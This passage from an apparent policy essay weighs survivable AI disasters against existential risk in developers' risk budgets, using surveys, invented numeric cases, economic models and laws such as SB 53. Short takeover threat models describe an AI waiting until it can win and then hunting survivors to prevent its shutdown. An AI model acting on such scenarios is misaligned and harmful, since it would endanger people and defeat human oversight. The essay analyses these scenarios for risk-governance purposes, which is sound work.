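A single ratio for "AI" mixes causes that behave very differently. Misuse ranges from emptying bank accounts to releasing a virus, and accidents vary just as widely. The 2026 panel's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They mostly expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

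*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, another survey, also points to a broad range of harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts about dangers ranging from discrimination to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so the result reveals little about how many people would die.

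Takeover by a capable AI is closer to all-or-nothing. An AI that expects people to resist has a reason to wait until it can win, and once it has won, people can't undo the result. But people might stop an attempt halfway, after millions of deaths, and some participants in the 2022 tournament imagined AI systems fighting each other for resources, with humans as collateral damage.

Invented numbers show how much the mixture hides:

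| Cause | Chance of disaster | Share that is existential | Existential risk | Survivable risk | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and accidents | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.02 |
| Takeover | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Both | 7% | 24% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 0.32 |

The combined figure of 0.32 isn't accurate for either takeover or misuse. Beckstead's exception holds for takeover, where survivable disasters add almost nothing to the total. Misuse resembles nuclear war or an ordinary pandemic, and Beckstead's argument for a dual focus fully applies to it. The exception therefore doesn't justify a developer leaving case A out of its budget if its model can help design viruses but can't act against humanity by itself.

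### Whether survivors could recover from an AI disaster

A hostile AI might keep attacking people to prevent them from shutting it down, and it would have that motive for as long as anyone could try. By contrast, a plague fades when it runs out of people to infect, and a war ends when the armies can no longer fight. If the AI hunted every group of survivors, Rodriguez's reassuring calculation about scattered groups would no longer apply.

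The risk from a continuing threat also adds up over time. If survivors need 100 years to rebuild and the AI has a 1% chance per year of ending their effort, they have a 37% chance of finishing. If they need 500 years, their chance of finishing is below 1%. So a slow recovery would almost certainly fail under attack, though it could still succeed after a plague.

Some tournament participants replied that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This is a better argument against extinction than against existential catastrophe. An AI could ignore every fishing village on Earth and still destroy any power station or chip factory that the villagers' descendants built. People would survive, but $R$, the chance of recovery, would be close to zero.

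Only a very capable AI could keep this up. An AI that triggered the war in case B would lose its electricity and spare parts along with everyone else, unless it controlled enough robots to run the power stations and chip factories itself. In case A, the danger comes from a person who used AI to make a virus, and the AI has no goal of its own that requires hunting survivors. Persistence is therefore mostly another reason to treat takeover as existential, and it doesn't make $R$ low for AI disasters in general.

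Misuse does leave a dangerous model behind, though. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are files that anyone who has them can copy. After case A, somebody else could use the same model to design another virus, and a government that banned the model might not find every copy. Nuclear weapons also outlast a war, but nobody can copy a warhead as easily as a file.

The weights could remain dangerous even after case B. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so survivors with a few working computers could run a dangerous AI long before they could build one or had the institutions to control it. That would lower $s$, their chance of avoiding a later existential catastrophe. The risk is greatest if rebuilding takes decades, because over several centuries most of the drives holding the weights would probably fail.

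The same files could speed up recovery. A working AI model could supply some of the practical know-how that books can't, for example by answering an apprentice's follow-up questions or helping to find the fault in a particular machine. Small models can run on a laptop powered by a solar panel. After case A, AI could also help develop treatments and fill in for absent workers, if people were still willing to use it.

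After an AI disaster that doesn't involve a hostile AI, $R$ could well be higher than after a plague or war of the same size, while $s$ could be lower. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### How smaller disasters could add up

So far, each disaster has been a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), calls this the decisive picture of AI risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who treats it as part of what "catastrophe" means. Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

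Kasirzadeh's example starts in 2035. Convincing fake videos have left people unable to agree on basic facts, criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and governments watch everyone. By 2040, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots begin. Many people no longer believe official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more trusting and stable world might have restored the power and recovered.

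A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose society's resilience, measured as the largest shock it can survive, starts at 100. Each smaller disaster lowers resilience by 15 points, and society regains half of its total loss before the next one. Resilience then settles into a cycle between 70 and 85, so society can always survive a shock of 60.

If the disasters come twice as often, society has half as long to recover and regains only about 29% of its losses each time, so the low point falls to about 49. A shock of 60 just after one of the smaller disasters would now be fatal, even though no single disaster has become worse.

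One objection is that societies adapt between shocks. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, but people may also install backup power, learn to spot fake videos or pass better laws. If these changes cut the damage from each disaster from 15 points to 10, the low point at the faster pace rises from 49 to about 66, and society again survives the shock of 60.

Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that no past collapse of a civilization ended humanity, by pointing out that the modern world is far more connected. COVID-19 began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence of adaptation, because the same connections let scientists share the virus's genetic sequence and produce vaccines within a year.

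Adaptation is least reliable when technology changes quickly. In the 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adjust. Defenses against one kind of attack may not work against the next, and people might respond to AI attacks by giving AI control of more of their infrastructure.

Kasirzadeh gives no probability for the accumulative path and says researchers still need to build models of it and check them against historical data. Until they do, the path is plausible, but how much risk it adds is unknown. Even so, it makes event-based accounting look arbitrary, because that method would attribute the whole collapse to the final blackout and give every earlier disaster a weight of zero. If ten smaller disasters together made a fatal collapse two percentage points more likely, outcome-based accounting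 would assign them an average of 0.2 points each. A developer responsible for one of them could easily dismiss such a small share, which is a reason to keep a budget for society as a whole as well as for each company.

### If AI settles everything soon

Some people would discount all of this because they expect transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If that AI then settles humanity's future, for good or ill, nobody will spend centuries rebuilding, and a lesser disaster would matter only through its effect on the transition to advanced AI.

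A short wait before the transition also leaves less time for lesser disasters. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance per year of a survivable AI catastrophe before the transition, and the transition itself carries a 5% existential risk. Over 25 years, the survivable risk adds up to about 4.9%, almost the same as the existential risk. Over three years, it adds up to only 0.6%, which is far smaller than the existential risk even if given a weight of 1. The gap is narrower if the yearly risk rises steeply as AI improves.

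Forecasters are unsure when AGI will arrive. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

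These dates are much earlier than the ones forecasters gave in 2022. In a survey after that year's tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, though for a somewhat different definition of AGI, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Even the 2026 forecasts may be too cautious. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

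The early arrival of AGI would not by itself rule out wars, elections or pandemics. The panel defined AGI as AI that can beat a strong professional at most desk work at a reasonable cost. Experts gave only an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans, the top of their scale.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also seem to have expected the danger to continue. In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Their median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, which puts roughly two thirds of the risk at least 30 years after AGI arrives. The experts' medians for the same dates, 6% and 7%, fit the idea of a decisive transition much better.

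Even if AI does determine the long-term future, a catastrophe can still have a large effect on the transition to advanced AI. A pandemic could distract governments and make companies less willing to cooperate just when they had to decide how to control a superintelligence. Someone who expects that decision next year should give those effects heavy weight, even if they ignore how slowly farming and industry would recover.

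The short-timelines argument also fails for the largest disasters because they would change the timelines. Case B destroys the chip factories, power grids and companies that were about to build transformative AI. This could delay a transition that was two years away by two centuries, and the survivors would face the usual questions about recovery, later risk and values. The argument works best for disasters like case A, which leave AI development running.

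Most people should also be unsure about the timing. Suppose someone is 70% confident that AI will settle everything soon, and would then give case A a weight of 0.01 for its effect on the transition. In a slower world, they would give it 0.05. If they think equal value is at stake either way, the average weight is 0.022, more than twice the weight at which the pandemic risk makes system X the better choice.

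## Reasons to count the deaths themselves

Most people would want to prevent case A, the AI-assisted pandemic, simply because it would kill 500 million people. The arguments about recovery, later risk and the quality of the future leave this reason out. They all concern what follows a catastrophe, and someone who thinks that only the long run matters could accept every one of them. Governments already spend money to prevent deaths for their own sake, and on some moral views even extinction is bad mostly because of the deaths.

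### What governments pay to save a life

US agencies judge safety rules partly by the "value of a statistical life". If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that kill at least five billion people. They rely mostly on Ord's estimates and put the chance of such a disaster from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

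They propose a ten-year US program that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The program therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves

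$$0.00055\times 330{,}000{,}000=181{,}500$$

American lives on average. At $7 million each, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefits only after ten years, and they discount those benefits by 7% per year. In trillions of dollars, the program is worth

$$\frac{1.27}{1.07^{10}}\approx 0.646$$

or $646 billion, well above its cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the program passes even if nobody else counts. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

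The least certain number is the 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it as modest, since the program would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. But on their most cautious assumptions, a program half as effective would fail the test.

The case for preventing pandemics is more secure because it can draw on experience. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion per year, which is more than the proposed pandemic measures would cost. COVID-19 killed a small fraction of the number who would die in case A, and nobody needs a theory about the far future to justify preventing either.

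### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to act on the premise that the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. A government that did so would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents never leave, or large salaries for researchers who stay away from slightly risky technologies. Voters would soon remove such a government. Policies based on cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use, seldom make people pay much more than their own safety is worth to them.

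Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save lives cheaply in the near term, so both policies would fund them. Once those are funded, further spending achieves less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Safer research that halves the first chance would cut the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, and so would a detection system that halves the second. But once either measure is in place, adding the other removes only 0.25 percentage points.

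The example shows why returns diminish but not how large the remaining gap would be, and Shulman and Thornley give no overall estimate. Someone who thinks the future is astronomically valuable would still make great sacrifices for the last 0.25 points. The gap could also be wider if the best way to reduce existential risk were to delay a very profitable technology, because cost-benefit analysis would count the lost profits, products and cures.

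The two policies differ most clearly on survivable disasters. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5% but the existential risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Cost-benefit analysis gives high priority to preventing the war, while someone concerned only with existential risk would probably move some of the money to AI and pandemics. The policies also differ on refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild, since these would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would spend as much on refuges as citizens want to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

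### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. People would pay that sum only once, to protect all their remaining years.

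Spending may not reduce the risk much, so Jones builds a model in which AI poses a single extinction risk of 1% at the end of ten years. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If future generations are given no value, the best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises the best share to 29.5%.

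To a close approximation, spending is worthwhile when

$$\xi\times T\times W>1$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years before the danger arrives, and $W$ is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the main example, the product of the three is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

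Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but in 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The model therefore gives good reason to think large spending could be justified, but it can't show that useful ways to spend the money exist.

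Jones models extinction, but the selfish version of the model depends on each person's chance of dying. A 1% chance of extinction gives everyone a 1% chance of death, and so does a one-in-six chance of case A. Someone who cares only about their own survival should pay about the same amount to prevent either.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari asks whether human extinction is just the death of every individual, and also mentions catastrophes that don't end in death, such as an extreme concentration of power. Valuing only lives saved leaves a serious gap. If AI systems took permanent control of the world with few deaths, as in case C, the estimated loss would be almost zero. The value of a statistical life is therefore a good reason to add survivable catastrophes to a risk budget, but it is a poor replacement for existential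 risk.

### If only people who will exist anyway count

Parfit's comparison of the two wars depends on counting the prevention of future lives as a loss. On a person-affecting view, preventing those lives is not a loss in itself. This idea is also called neutrality.

With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction adds 80 million more. If only deaths count, the war is 99 times as bad as the further step to extinction, so extinction is only slightly worse than the war. The same calculation that made case B about 90% as bad as extinction gives case A a weight of about 0.06, even if recovery is certain.

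Near-extinction could even be worse than extinction on some versions of this view. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. If the survivors' descendants faced centuries of hunger and violence, their suffering would count against the war that left survivors, whereas extinction would have prevented that suffering.

Thorstad (2023) notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that neutrality, which gives possible people no weight, may hold up even against astronomical numbers, but a small discount may not. If the Earth could support $10^{17}$ future lives, someone who counted each as a millionth of a present life would still value them at 100 billion present lives. Parfit's ranking would stand unless the discount were more than ten times as steep.

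Public opinion doesn't clearly favor either side. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Many people may therefore overlook future lives rather than reject their value. Even so, a risk budget that ignores near-extinction would conflict with most people's first reaction, and with the judgment of many who have thought about the future.

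### How background risk shrinks the future

The deaths can also matter on a view that counts future people fully, if humanity probably won't last long. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high should expect a short future. In the basic model of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, each century has the same value $v$ and carries the same existential risk $r$. The expected value of the future is

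$$V=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly 1,000 if the risk is 0.1%. Surprisingly, a higher estimate of the risk therefore makes the future less worth protecting.

A rough calculation shows what this means for case A. If each of its 500 million victims loses 40 years of life, the total loss is 20 billion years. A century with eight billion people contains 800 billion years of life, so the deaths cost about a fortieth of a century. Dividing this by the value of the future gives the weight of the deaths alone:

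| Existential risk per century | Value of the future, in centuries | Weight of the deaths in case A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 4 | 0.006 |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 15 | 0.002 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 641 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% forever | 999 | 0.00003 |

In the first row, the deaths alone account for more than half of the 0.01 needed to make system X, which has the lower pandemic risk, the better choice. Small effects on recovery or later risk could account for the rest.

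The third row contains the main reply to Thorstad. If humanity is in a short time of perils and will soon be much safer, the future regains most of its value and the deaths become a tiny part of the total again. Thorstad accepts this but points out that the danger has to fall soon and then stay very low. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do a lot to survive it, but if the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

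Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting humanity to be safe soon. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. Richer societies may want to spend more on safety, but new technology may create dangers faster than those societies can control them. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission for an AI risk budget, because that argument is one of the main reasons to expect the danger to be brief.

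The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that nobody should be confident that the danger will last, and that even a modest chance of reaching near-zero risk keeps the expected future enormous. This holds in the model. If there is a 10% chance of a two-century time of perils and a 90% chance of permanent 20% risk, the future is worth about 68 centuries, 17 times as much as if the 20% risk were certain to be permanent. One reader objected that the case for reducing existential risk then depends on extra assumptions that many people don't accept, including that powerful AI will be able to remove other dangers.

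Thorstad has another argument that doesn't depend on background risk. Estimates of the future population often assume that people will grow in number to fill the space available. But birth rates are falling, and one projection implies that no more than 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, even without a catastrophe. If the population won't grow back to a fixed level, a disaster that kills 6% of people, evenly across ages, also prevents about 6% of future births. The weight of case A would then be about 0.06, even for someone who counts future people fully. Thorstad cites work by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that the effect of wars and famines on the number of future lives may be within a factor of 10 to 100 of the effect of extinction.

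This argument depends heavily on birth rates staying low for centuries. Thorstad concedes that such projections could be wrong, and people with larger families, new reproductive technology or digital minds could reverse the decline. If the population returned to its old level, most of the loss would be temporary.

### When a decision-maker is unsure which view is right

Few people are certain whether people who might never exist matter morally, or how long humanity will last. *Democratising Risk* describes accommodating different values as a general challenge for the study of existential risk. A developer can't avoid this problem by leaving mass deaths out of its risk budget. Doing so gives the deaths a weight of zero, which is correct only if every view that counts them is certainly false.

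One option is to average the weights across views, as with uncertainty about the facts. Suppose a developer is 80% confident in a long-run view that gives case A a weight of 0.001, and 20% confident in a view that counts only deaths among the living and gives case A a weight of 0.06. The average is about 0.013, enough to make system X the better choice. The developer would need only about 15% confidence in the second view to prefer X.

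This average treats an existential catastrophe as equally bad on both views. Someone who favors the long-run view can object that it is far worse on that view. If each lost life counts the same on both views, extinction means the loss of perhaps $10^{17}$ lives on the long-run view and eight billion on the other. Weighting the views by these stakes as well as by the developer's confidence brings the average back to 0.001. The deaths still count, but too little to affect any decision.

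If the larger stakes determine the weight, it stays at 0.001 even when the developer is 99.9% sure that only people alive today matter. Strangely, the developer would then choose system Y, which causes about 42 million more expected deaths among the living than X does, because of a view it thinks is almost certainly false.

The comparison also assumes that a lost life is the same unit on both views. Someone who thinks preventing a life is no loss need not accept that extinction would be minor by the other view's standards. Deciding by the larger stakes also raises MacAskill and Assadi's problem of theories with ever larger stakes. Bentham's Bulldog accepts something close to this result, arguing that any chance of creating infinite value would outweigh everything finite. But, as one reader replied, every available action has some chance of leading to infinite value, so this reasoning gives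 no way to choose between actions.

Treating the stakes as equal has a drawback too. If humanity's possible future were a thousand times larger than anyone had thought, the long-run view would gain no influence, even though far more would be at stake on that view. Neither method is clearly right, but ignoring the deaths requires much more confidence in weighting views by their stakes than anyone has justified.

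Shulman and Thornley suggest a political compromise that avoids comparing the stakes. People who care most about the far future would commit to policies that pass a cost-benefit test, one that counts what their fellow citizens are willing to pay to help future generations, and would not press in private for more. In return, they could expect wider support for measures that also reduce existential risk. The same bargain could apply to an AI developer, but people who care most about preventing 500 million deaths would gain nothing from a budget that gives those deaths no weight.

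## Whether mass-casualty events belong in an AI risk budget

A developer who agrees that the deaths in case A matter still has to decide where to put them in its risk budget. Suppose it has trained a model that is very good at biology. Under plan Q, it publishes the model's weights so that researchers everywhere can search the model for hidden goals. This makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also lets anyone use the model to design a virus. Under plan P, the developer keeps the weights private. The risks, which are invented, look like this:

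| | Existential risk | Risk of case A | Expected deaths from case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 0.5% | 1% | 5 million |
| Plan Q | 0.4% | 10% | 50 million |

As in the earlier choice between systems X and Y, the option with the lower existential risk is expected to kill more people.

### Four designs for the budget

The limits in this table are also invented.

| Design | Limits | What the developer has to estimate | Better plan |
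|---|---|---|---|
| Existential-only | 0.5% existential risk | Existential risk | Q |
| One weighted total | 1% in total, with a weight of 0.125 for case A | Both risks and the weight | P |
| Separate limits | 0.5% existential risk, 2% risk of case A | Both risks | P |
| Existential limit, with deaths as a tie-breaker | 0.5% existential risk | Both risks, and how close counts as a tie | Depends on what counts as a tie |

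An existential-only budget is the simplest option, but it would allow a plan that made the pandemic certain, as long as existential risk stayed within the limit. If the budget is outcome-based, the developer also has to estimate how much the pandemic would raise later existential risk. If it raises that risk by one percentage point, total existential risk is 0.51% for P and 0.50% for Q, so Q is still slightly safer. P has the lower total if the increase is more than about 1.1 points.

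The abrupt threshold in event-based accounting also gives a developer a way to cheat. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing case B, the AI-triggered war, and survivors would have a 49% chance of rebuilding. With $\alpha$ at 50%, paying for enough shelters to raise that chance to 51% would remove the war's entire 1% from the budget, even though the war would be just as likely. In an outcome-based budget, the same shelters would reduce the war's share only from 0.51% to 0.49%.

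With one weighted total, P and Q are equal when

$$0.5+1\times w=0.4+10\times w$$

which gives a weight of about 0.011. Any higher weight favors P. At 0.125, P totals 0.625% and Q totals 1.65%, so Q breaks the 1% limit. But the estimates of case A's weight run from almost zero to about 0.06, depending on what people believe about the future and whose lives count. A developer who wanted Q could pick a weight of 0.01, one who wanted P could pick 0.0125, and nobody could prove either of them wrong. Somebody with no stake in the result should therefore fix the weight before the developer compares its plans.

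A weighted total also lets a developer trade one kind of risk for another. If pandemic risk has a weight of 0.125, cutting it from 10% to 2% allows one more percentage point of existential risk. That is a fair trade if the weight is right, but if the true weight is 0.01, the added existential risk is more than 12 times as large as the weighted reduction in pandemic risk.

Separate limits rule out this trade. Q fails because its pandemic risk is five times the limit, however low its existential risk is. The developer doesn't need a weight, although whoever sets the limits has to judge how much of each danger is tolerable. But strict limits can reject the safer of two plans. A plan with a 2.1% pandemic risk and a 0.01% existential risk would fail, while one with 2% and 0.5% would pass, even though the first is much safer at any plausible weight. Limits also don't rank the plans that pass. A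 weighted total could rank them, and an error in the weight would then do less damage because both limits would still apply.

Separate limits are easiest to evade by splitting the work into several projects. Five independent projects that each have a 2% chance of causing case A have a combined chance of nearly 10%. The limits therefore have to cover all of a developer's projects together, and society needs limits that cover all developers. The definition of a mass-casualty event also matters, because a threshold of 100 million deaths would allow a plan that will probably kill 90 million people.

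If the developer uses deaths only to break ties, the choice between P and Q depends on what counts as a tie. If a tie means exactly equal existential risk, the developer chooses Q, and deaths almost never affect its decisions. But nobody can measure existential risk to within 0.1 percentage points, so the developer might treat any two plans that close together as tied. It would then choose P, which causes fewer deaths.

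But suppose a third plan, T, has a 0.3% existential risk and a 20% pandemic risk. Q ties with T on existential risk and beats it on deaths, and P beats Q in the same way. Yet T beats P because its existential risk is 0.2 points lower, which is too large a gap to count as a tie. The developer can therefore get any of the three plans by choosing which two to compare first. Treating every plan within the 0.5% limit as tied on existential risk fixes this problem, and P wins. However, the developer then gets no credit for lowering existential risk from 0.5% to 0.01%. And if T were the only plan, the developer could go ahead with it, because there is no limit on deaths.

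Of the four designs, separate limits give a developer the fewest ways to get the answer it wants.

### How laws and companies count now

Existing laws set the bar for a catastrophe far below case A. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The incident has to involve at least one of the following:

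- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

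Neither law limits how likely a catastrophe may be. Large developers have to publish a safety framework with thresholds they choose, and follow it. SB 53 therefore wouldn't stop a developer from choosing Q, as long as its framework allowed the choice and the developer described the risks honestly.

The European Union comes closer to a risk budget. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign have to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, including four the code specifies: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a safety margin. The code sets no minimum death toll for a major risk. A risk is more likely to count as major if it is hard or impossible to reverse,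 but irreversibility isn't required.

Each company decides for itself what is acceptable. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to set their criteria in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. A developer couldn't switch to a weight of 0.01 after noticing that it favored Q, but could still start with that weight.

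OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with these laws, adopts the legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For its own decisions, OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets an even higher threshold. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves SB 53's thresholds to separate documents. For new biological and chemical weapons, the threshold is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Another part of the policy resembles outcome-based accounting in that it covers sabotage by AI systems that would make a later global catastrophe substantially and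 irreversibly more likely, whether or not the sabotage itself hurts anyone.

These thresholds determine which events count as catastrophic, not how much weight each event should get. Case A would kill ten million times as many people as SB 53 requires for a catastrophe, so the two events aren't equally bad even if both are called catastrophic. An earlier draft of the bill put the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. When lawmakers changed it to 50, they changed the point at which developers have to start assessing and disclosing a risk, not the moral weight of a death.

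Similarly, Anthropic's high threshold doesn't mean the company gives smaller disasters no weight, because it has other policies for those. The laws show that legislators think 50 deaths are worth regulating regardless of the long-term effect on humanity. The law therefore doesn't support giving case A no weight, but it doesn't support a weight of 0.125 either.

A casualty threshold can also miss existential failures. If AI took permanent control with few deaths, as in case C, the event would meet SB 53's definition only if it also caused more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. A series of smaller disasters that slowly weakened society might never meet it.

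### Whether a broader budget would lose its focus

People who want the budget to cover only existential failures often complain that the word "catastrophe" covers too much. Under SB 53, a cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property can count as one even if it injures nobody. Some people who work on AI safety also suspect that companies like the word because it lets them avoid talking about extinction.

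Counting all catastrophes together could hide an increase in existential risk. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of causing a $1 billion cyberattack and a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If it halves the first risk but doubles the second, its chance of causing some kind of catastrophe falls from about 20% to 11%, so it could report great progress despite the higher existential risk.

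This happens because the company counts every catastrophe equally. In a weighted budget, small disasters count for almost nothing. If only deaths among people now alive count, an attack that kills 10,000 people, like case D, has about one 800,000th the weight of an event that kills everyone. A hundred such attacks, all certain to happen, would add 0.0125 percentage points to the total. A budget with separate limits could exclude such attacks by covering only events that kill at least a million people.

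Competition for people's attention is harder to fix. Small incidents bring victims, lawyers and reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives it 72 hours. Under the EU code, a developer must report even a single death within 10 days. Existential risk has no such deadlines, so a busy safety team could keep putting it off. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important.

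These are good reasons to give existential risk its own limit and staff, but they don't justify leaving out case A, which is neither small nor frequent.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) has the opposite worry, that a narrow focus on extinction crowds out work on failures that engineers can already measure and fix. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risk. The review shows how varied the field is, but it is poor evidence of crowding out. If anything, it suggests that extinction was getting little attention in academic journals.

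A related objection to a broader budget is that effort goes wherever people can measure progress. OpenAI treats a capability as a serious risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the risk is measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes its cyberattack tiers as measurable thresholds but calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Loss of control is the danger most closely connected with an AI takeover, so OpenAI's best measurements don't cover the area where existential risk is likely to be highest.

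Suppose a safety team can either cut pandemic risk from 10% to 9% and prove it with tests, or cut existential risk by 0.2 percentage points without being able to prove it. If a pandemic counts 0.125 times as much as an existential catastrophe, the work on existential risk is worth more. A manager who has to demonstrate results would probably choose the pandemic work anyway.

One remedy is to assign a deliberately high figure to any risk that nobody has measured well. OpenAI says it has done something similar, sometimes treating a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A developer would then gain room in its budget by learning more about takeover risk, provided the risk turned out to be lower than the assigned figure. An existential-only budget would need this remedy even more, because nearly everything in it is hard to measure.

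### What smaller failures can teach

Nobody can check an estimate of existential risk against a record of past existential catastrophes. Smaller failures do leave a record. Suppose a developer expects two serious losses of control per year and thinks each has a 1-in-4,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. Over ten years, the existential risk is

$$2\times 10\times \frac{1}{4{,}000}=0.5\%$$

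If it then sees ten losses of control per year instead of two, and has no reason to change the 1-in-4,000 figure, it should raise its estimate fivefold, to 2.5%, correcting the error without needing a disaster to reveal it.

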